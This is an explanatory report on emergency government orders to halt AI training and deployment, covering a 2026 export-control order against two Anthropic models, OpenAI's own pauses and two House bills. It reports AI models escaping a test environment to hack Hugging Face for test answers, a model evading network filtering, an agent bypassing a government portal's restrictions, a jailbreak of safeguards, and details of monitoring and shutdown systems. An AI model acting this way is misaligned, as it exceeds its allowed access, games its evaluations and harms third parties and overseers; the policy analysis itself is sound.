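# Emergency halt orders for AI training and deployment without a prior hearing

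## What an emergency halt order is and what it stops

An emergency halt order is a binding government order to stop or restrict the training, internal use or deployment of an AI model before the developer has had a hearing. The developer can contest the order only after it takes effect. Lawyers call this kind of government action summary action. US officials have long had such powers in other fields. A health inspector can seize spoiled food, and a federal mine inspector can order miners out of a dangerous mine, without first giving the owner a hearing.

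Halting AI systems became a practical question in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily took two models from the AI company Anthropic offline. In July, after models from its rival OpenAI broke into another company's systems, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown outright, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Both episodes concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which bills usually define by the amount or cost of the computing power used to train them.

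The US Constitution guarantees due process, meaning fair procedure when the government takes liberty or property, which ordinarily requires a hearing first (a prior hearing). An emergency halt order postpones the hearing until after the order takes effect. Revoking a licence also ends an activity, but an agency normally decides to do so only after both sides have presented their evidence, and the company must have needed a licence to begin with. A fine penalises past conduct and leaves the model running, so a rich enough company can pay and carry on. Fines can also help enforce a halt. Under the July bill, a company that ignored a shutdown order would owe up to $20 million a day.

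### Training, internal use, hosted deployment and published weights

An emergency halt order can stop the training of a model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training adjusts these weights over weeks or months on thousands of chips. The developer periodically saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint, partly to guard against hardware failure. If the run stops, engineers can usually load the last checkpoint and continue, losing only the work done since. A training halt is therefore reversible in most cases, though it leaves the chips idle and delays the schedule.

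An emergency order that halts only training keeps a model from becoming more capable, but it doesn't prevent anyone with access to existing checkpoints from running them. Late in a training run, the most recent checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

Training also has stages with different risks. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and takes no actions. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives scores. Many of those tasks require it to write and run code or use other software on real computers, so an accident can happen before training is over.

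Internal use means the developer's own use of a model, e.g., for programming, research or testing. It begins before any release and can involve models that the public never sees. The incident that prompted the July bill happened during internal use. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their tendency to refuse for the test. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's July 21 account (OpenAI, 2026), the models found a way out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. OpenAI later noted in a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own infrastructure.

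One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an order limited to deployed models would not have covered it. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Someone drafting an order against an unreleased model might want to require the same, because ending a test still leaves a file that someone can copy or run again.

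The bill followed within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, cited the hack in arguing for it, Politico reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. It takes two forms, which a halt order affects very differently. In hosted deployment, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can cut off all outside users at once by switching off the service. This prevents them from misusing the model and stops any harm it was causing through their use. The developer's staff can still use the model internally and train its successor unless the order also covers those activities.

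Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own machines. An order can make the developer take down its download page and cancel the next version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. The developer cannot shut those copies down either, because they do not run on its servers. After the July intrusion, for example, Hugging Face had begun to reconstruct the attack with open-source models of its own by the time OpenAI's staff made contact. For open weights, an emergency order is therefore most effective before publication. Afterwards, the government would have to pursue the people running the copies, many of them abroad or unknown.

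### The OpenAI pauses of 2026

No government has had to test most parts of an emergency halt order by enforcing them, but OpenAI paused parts of its own work twice in 2026. Those pauses are the best available evidence of what a halt involves.

The first followed the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs individually to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale. A second reason for the slowdown was preliminary evidence that an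 unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's internal safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level, and describes the pause as OpenAI's first over safety.

So even a company that wanted to stop, and knew its own systems, did not stop everything. It halted one stage of training on some models and restarted the rest job by job. It also gave safety research priority when it moved work to the new, more secure environments, because the security measures had delayed that research too. A government order to "cease all operations" would stop work on a remedy as well as the hazardous activity.

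The second pause came in September. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* that a research model in a restricted training environment had found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. Engineers could have reloaded a checkpoint of the model involved, but OpenAI decided not to resume its training and planned a fresh run instead.

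*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of these safeguards, dates this pause from September 20 to October 1. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision on Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI had disclosed several other incidents. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company did not announce until October 23 that training and internal use had resumed, and by then it had barred frontier training from the internet. Someone relying on public announcements would have learned of the start of the pause five days late and of its end about three weeks late, so an official supervising a compulsory halt would need reports from inside the company.

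These pauses were voluntary. Under an emergency halt order, the government would set the scope, and the developer could not restart on its own judgment. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and nobody else had a say in whether that confidence was justified. One company's pause also does not bind its competitors. Anthropic did not pause. In August it took the view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that stops alone loses ground to competitors that continue, which is a reason to expect voluntary pauses to be short.

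### How quickly a model can stop

OpenAI's emergency stop failed during the September escape. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system, in place by November, that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A job needs permission each time it uses the model to generate something. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks it as terminated, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request. This can take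 up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses a temporary store of recent answers, which takes that long to update. The design is fail-closed, meaning that if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to its other research. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised architecture and have their own means of taking a model down. A developer that has built such a switch could hardly claim that it cannot comply immediately, at least for the jobs the switch controls. Control Room blocks a model from generating output, which stops reinforcement learning because that process needs the model's attempts at each task. Drafters should note that pretraining does not use such attempts, so on OpenAI's description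 a pretraining run would need a separate switch.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they also leave out the time it takes someone to notice the danger and decide. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to conclusively show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass before anyone gives the command, even with people on call who can read the logs.

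Officials cannot order a halt to something that nobody has reported, however quickly the system could be shut off. TechSpot reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and that the authorities learned of it only in September.

### Why act before a hearing

OpenAI's rule for its own staff is to stop first and finish the inquiry later. This is easier for the company than for a government, because the company holds the evidence, bears the consequences of its own false alarms, and can reverse a mistake the same afternoon. A government that halts a model imposes those consequences on someone else, often with only partial information. It also has not yet heard from the developer, which is best placed to correct that information.

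A hearing on contested technical evidence takes weeks, which is too long to prevent some harms. The escaped run in September lasted under three hours, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be over long before a judge had read the first brief. But a developer can use a hearing to show that the alarm was false, that the flaw is already closed, or that a narrower restriction would do, so an order issued without one is more likely to be wrong. A mistaken order takes away a service that customers depend on and delays researchers' work. OpenAI called the cost and delay of securing its research environments "great", even though it had chosen them. The rest of the design of such a power follows from this conflict between speed and accuracy, including how near the danger must be, how much proof an official needs, and how soon the later hearing must come.

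As of December 2026, no federal law specifically authorizes the government to halt an AI model, though two bills in Congress would. When the first reports of the Hugging Face incident reached Washington in July, lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, which left the technology to state laws and general-purpose statutes, Roll Call observed. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. For now, a federal official who wants to stop a model at once has to use a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did in June with export control law.

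## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department's June order was the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials framed it as an export control, and its terms restricted only foreign nationals, but it led to every customer in the world losing access to both models within five hours.

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

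### From the warning to the shutdown

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that Fable was coming on June 9, and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on Thursday, June 11, during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

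Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had, but in all of them it had a day at most. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down over a "national security threat", with no further details. Politico reported, as relayed by Digital Today, that officials asked for a voluntary takedown within 24 hours and Anthropic refused. The company already knew of Amazon's finding, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night.

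The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a licence to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes that wording and reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

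The order exempted American users but covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to them as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export. It therefore applied to a Canadian living in San Francisco as well as a customer in Seoul, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company switched off both models for everyone. A delay of a few days might have let it build a check and keep serving Americans. Anyone drafting an order against one group of users should first find out whether the developer can identify that group.

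Anthropic's other models stayed up. Nothing in the order stopped the company from training new models, or its American staff from using these two.

### The partial release and the withdrawal

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, and officials said the restrictions would end once Anthropic addressed the government's security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Fortune (2026).

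In his second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks", the chance that Mythos 5 would reach people it shouldn't, and had found appropriate safeguards in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from the letter's text that the model could go without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model the public used, stayed under the full restriction.

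On June 30 a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. Fable's users got it back on July 1. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to three things:

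- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

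### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can add an item to those rules by publishing a regulation, which takes time. It can also use an is-informed letter to notify a single company privately that it needs a licence for a stated item or transaction, effective immediately. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

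Lutnick's June 12 letter was of this kind. It was based on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes.

One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. This fits a fear that Chinese intelligence might get hold of a hacking tool, but it is a much weaker ground for cutting off all foreigners. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Commerce could reply that a user anywhere might pass access on, though Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant.

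The other was section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It directs the Secretary to control the export of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and permits interim controls. Subsection (a), in the text on FindLaw, requires the identification process to include a public notice and comment period. A challenger can therefore argue that an interim control reaches only technology that has already gone through that process. Commerce's natural answer is that an interim control would be of little use if it had to wait for the process to finish.

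Both provisions apply to exports, so the order also depends on the premise that a foreigner who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. This is the most disputed step. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and in 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under export control, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

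Commerce has two possible replies. It could argue that access gradually hands over the technology, because a rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of this practice, called distillation. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

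The other reply is that a model's answers could count as technology under the regulations, which define the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026) suggested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's order controlled the models themselves and did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

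Rozenshtein thought the weights were the best fit for export control. An order limited to the weights would have applied only to foreign employees with access to them, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, speaking after its publication, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

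### How far the Act limits review

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to give notice of a new rule and take comments, sets procedures for formal hearings, and lets an injured party ask a court to set aside an arbitrary or unlawful decision. The Export Control Reform Act, at section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from these provisions, including those on judicial review, with two listed exceptions.

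A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that the official had no power under the statute to issue it. Such claims are usually harder to win than an ordinary claim that an agency acted unreasonably. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations also provide for appeals within the agency, in *15 CFR Part 756*. Someone contesting an is-informed letter would first have to establish whether it counts as an "administrative action" under that part.

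The choice of statute matters because the 2018 Act, which Lutnick used, expressly excludes judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered export restrictions that the government was enforcing under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act because the older export statute had lapsed. The emergency act does not mention judicial review, so the court looked to the Administrative Procedure Act for it.

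### The government's case

Anthropic's description of Mythos supports the government's alarm. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so a broad failure of those safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos. David Sacks, who advises the administration, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

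Officials also worried about who already had Mythos. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos and later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

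This second concern explains why the order covered Mythos as well as Fable. The jailbreak has little bearing on Mythos, because Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards, and Mythos already had fewer safeguards when it was released to selected organisations.

In July the head of BIS, Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it had not needed to. Applications for export licences go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters do not need their approval. His answer covers the letter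 as a form of notice, but does not settle whether the government first had to identify the technology under section 4817.

### Objections from Anthropic, Congress and users

Anthropic disputed the danger more than the power to issue the order. It said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a codebase and fix the flaws in it. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, cutting off Fable took away little that attackers couldn't get from other models.

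These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong interest in getting its model back online. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the body Kessler had pointed to, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

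More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order in an open letter dated June 14, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Companies had been using the models to find security holes in their own systems, so the shutdown took a tool away from defenders as well. Some European lawmakers saw the shutdown as evidence that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology their countries relied on.

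On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo. They asked which technical evaluations supported the finding, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. Most of these questions could also be used to review a future halt order.

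The order also drew complaints about unequal treatment. An administration official told Axios that other models fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out after an earlier dispute with the Defense Department. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. The administration's June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show models to the government before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it, a threat that brings the scheme close to licensing.

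### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The only reported lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that on June 23 Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act, and it also brought claims under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Administrative Procedure Act claim would have had to overcome section 4821.

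The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No court therefore decided whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce can use the same theory again.

### Other existing powers

Officials can use export controls to cut off foreign users, and in June 2026 that was enough to take both Anthropic models offline for everyone. But export controls give officials no obvious way to stop a training run staffed by Americans on American servers.

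The emergency economic powers act has a similar limit. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use it to block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. The Harvard essay finds it a weaker basis for restricting Fable than export control, because the act protects trade in "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A related 2019 order on foreign threats to information technology, Executive Order 13873, was aimed at imports.

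Another candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Its central powers let the government require companies to fill its orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A lawyer might argue that allocation includes moving computing power away from a dangerous training run, but that would stretch an act designed to get things made. The FRONTIER Act, one of the two bills in Congress, contains an exclusivity clause that bears on whether officials could keep using statutes written for other purposes.

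### What the order lacked as a procedure

Four days before Lutnick's letter became public, Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order took effect quickly, which is the main requirement of an emergency power, but it lacked most of the safeguards that ordinarily accompany one.

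Lutnick gave no reasons, either publicly or in the letter to Anthropic. The company had to infer what to fix from conversations and from Amazon's report. Even if some of the evidence was secret, he could have named the type of danger and the safeguard that had failed.

The order also set no criteria for release. An instruction to "address our concerns" is hard to satisfy, particularly when officials, according to press accounts, were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. The eventual terms went well beyond the jailbreak and included cooperation on future models. Without criteria fixed at the start, an official can keep a model offline to obtain commitments that have little to do with the original hazard. Other developers could learn little from the outcome. As late as October, the administration had not released its framework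 for frontier models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

The order applied "until further notice", so it had no expiry date. If the talks had failed, it would have stayed in force without the government having to justify it again.

Lutnick did not schedule a later hearing either. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the restriction, and with no set date for an independent body to examine the evidence. The company negotiated instead, and the official who had signed the order decided when to end it.

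## Two bills in Congress that would create the power

On July 23, 2026, about three weeks after the June restrictions ended, members of the House introduced two bills that would each give a cabinet secretary express power to stop a frontier model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a broad bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders in response to a risk, before anyone is hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is a much shorter amendment to the Homeland Security Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only in response to an incident.

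### What a FRONTIER Act order can stop

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The power would cover every company that has trained or begun to train such a model, whatever its revenue.

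An order can cover all or part of an activity. The Secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or make the restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. In June, for example, such an order could have kept Fable from the public until Anthropic added a classifier against Amazon's technique, without restricting Mythos.

The bill treats storing a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but does not include storage among the activities an order can suspend. The Secretary could probably require a company to encrypt a model's weights as a condition of continuing to use the model internally. It is less clear that the Secretary could order a company to secure the weights of a model it had stopped using.

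The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order, renewable every 90 days, needs a written finding with facts and reasons. Even before a provisional order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can issue an order without this step only by determining in writing that the risk is too imminent to allow it.

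### The danger threshold

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

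- giving help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Some large accidents fall outside this list. If a grid operator followed a model's bad advice and caused a $2 billion blackout, the damage would pass the threshold, but the model would have done none of the three things.

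Anthropic's main factual argument in June, that other models could find the same software flaws, might or might not have succeeded under these definitions. The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so Anthropic could not use a rival's chatbot to meet that exclusion. It could still have argued that help from several public models is "publicly available" under the weapons item. A drafter should settle which of the two provisions governs.

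### Whether a standing danger is "imminent"

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" and "impending" describe the risk, and the definition doesn't require the harm itself to be near. Suppose a laboratory with poor security keeps a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and nobody knows of a plot to steal it. The risk of theft exists today, so on a plain reading it is "present" and the Secretary could act.

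A developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant, because any catastrophic risk that exists is a present one. Courts generally try to give every word of a statute some effect. The developer could also point to the bill's rules for outside verifiers, the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. A verifier that finds a model's safeguards inadequate must refer the matter to the Secretary if the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that some catastrophic risks are not imminent.

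The text would also support the government. The Secretary may skip notice only when a risk is too imminent to allow time for it, so the drafters evidently expected some imminent risks to leave time for notice and a cure. Repeated 90-day renewals also suit a continuing danger better than an attack expected tomorrow.

The text probably covers a danger whose timing is unknown, but an official who relied on that reading would risk a lawsuit. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by stating either that serious harm must be likely within a set period or that an ongoing risk is enough.

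### Contents, reach and penalties

An order must name the developer and the models, describe the conduct or circumstances that create the risk, and state its basis. It must also set out the restrictions, a timeline for compliance, the criteria for lifting the order, and any corrective action that would remove the danger, although the Secretary can issue an order even when no fix is known. Lutnick's June 12 letter would not have met these requirements because it gave no explanation and no criteria for lifting its restrictions.

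The Secretary would have to rescind the order once the developer meets the stated criteria, or once lifting it would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The second ground would make it harder for the Secretary to keep a model offline to obtain unrelated promises.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them, which could include a cloud company that runs the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model made by changing the halted model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, merging it with another model or compressing it. Without this rule, a developer could alter the weights slightly and present the result as a new model. By default, the order also covers any model developed after it takes effect and trained in substantial part on the halted model's weights, outputs or internal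 representations. A developer that uses each model to generate training data for the next could therefore have its next model halted too.

These rules extend the order to more models but don't change who must obey it. The order would not bind a stranger who has already downloaded published weights, because that person is not acting together with the developer.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction without showing irreparable harm, which courts ordinarily require. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully gets someone else to do so, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both.

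### The exclusivity clause and the June order

Federal officials could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8 or a statute that expressly refers to it. Any other action on this ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. This restriction expressly covers the President, and a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes it as applying to "any federal actor".

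Whether the clause would have blocked the June order depends on why Commerce acted. The order limited deployment, but its legal basis was the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the government could say that it had made no finding about a catastrophe. Anthropic could reply that the clause covers action based even "in substantial part" on the forbidden ground, and could cite David Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon. Because the order gave no reason, a court would have to determine why Commerce issued it.

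The clause might also encourage officials who want fewer constraints to understate a threat. It displaces other powers only where the danger is both imminent and catastrophic. Against a smaller or more distant danger, officials could still use export controls, without having to meet section 8's requirements for reasons and release criteria. A broad reading of "imminent" would leave less room for this, because it would bring more cases under section 8.

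The clause does not bind the states. The bill separately restricts new state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but halt orders are not on that list.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's duties and trigger

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would, through rules, require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from generating output (inference), cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to issue the rules within 90 days of enactment. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so a Commerce order might reach a company that had never tested its means of complying.

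The duty applies to a company that operates a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary can revise these definitions by rule. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider steps milder than a shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or returning users to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

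Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
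- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires any harm. The last is very broad, since a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal.

The government can use the bill's emergency power only after something on the list has happened, however broad the list is. That is narrower than the power described by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" does appear in the bill, but in the part about the shutdown capability that companies must build.

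The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. This exclusion might cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that intrusion and to the dangers that led to the June order. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test ended when the models broke out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But OpenAI could rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

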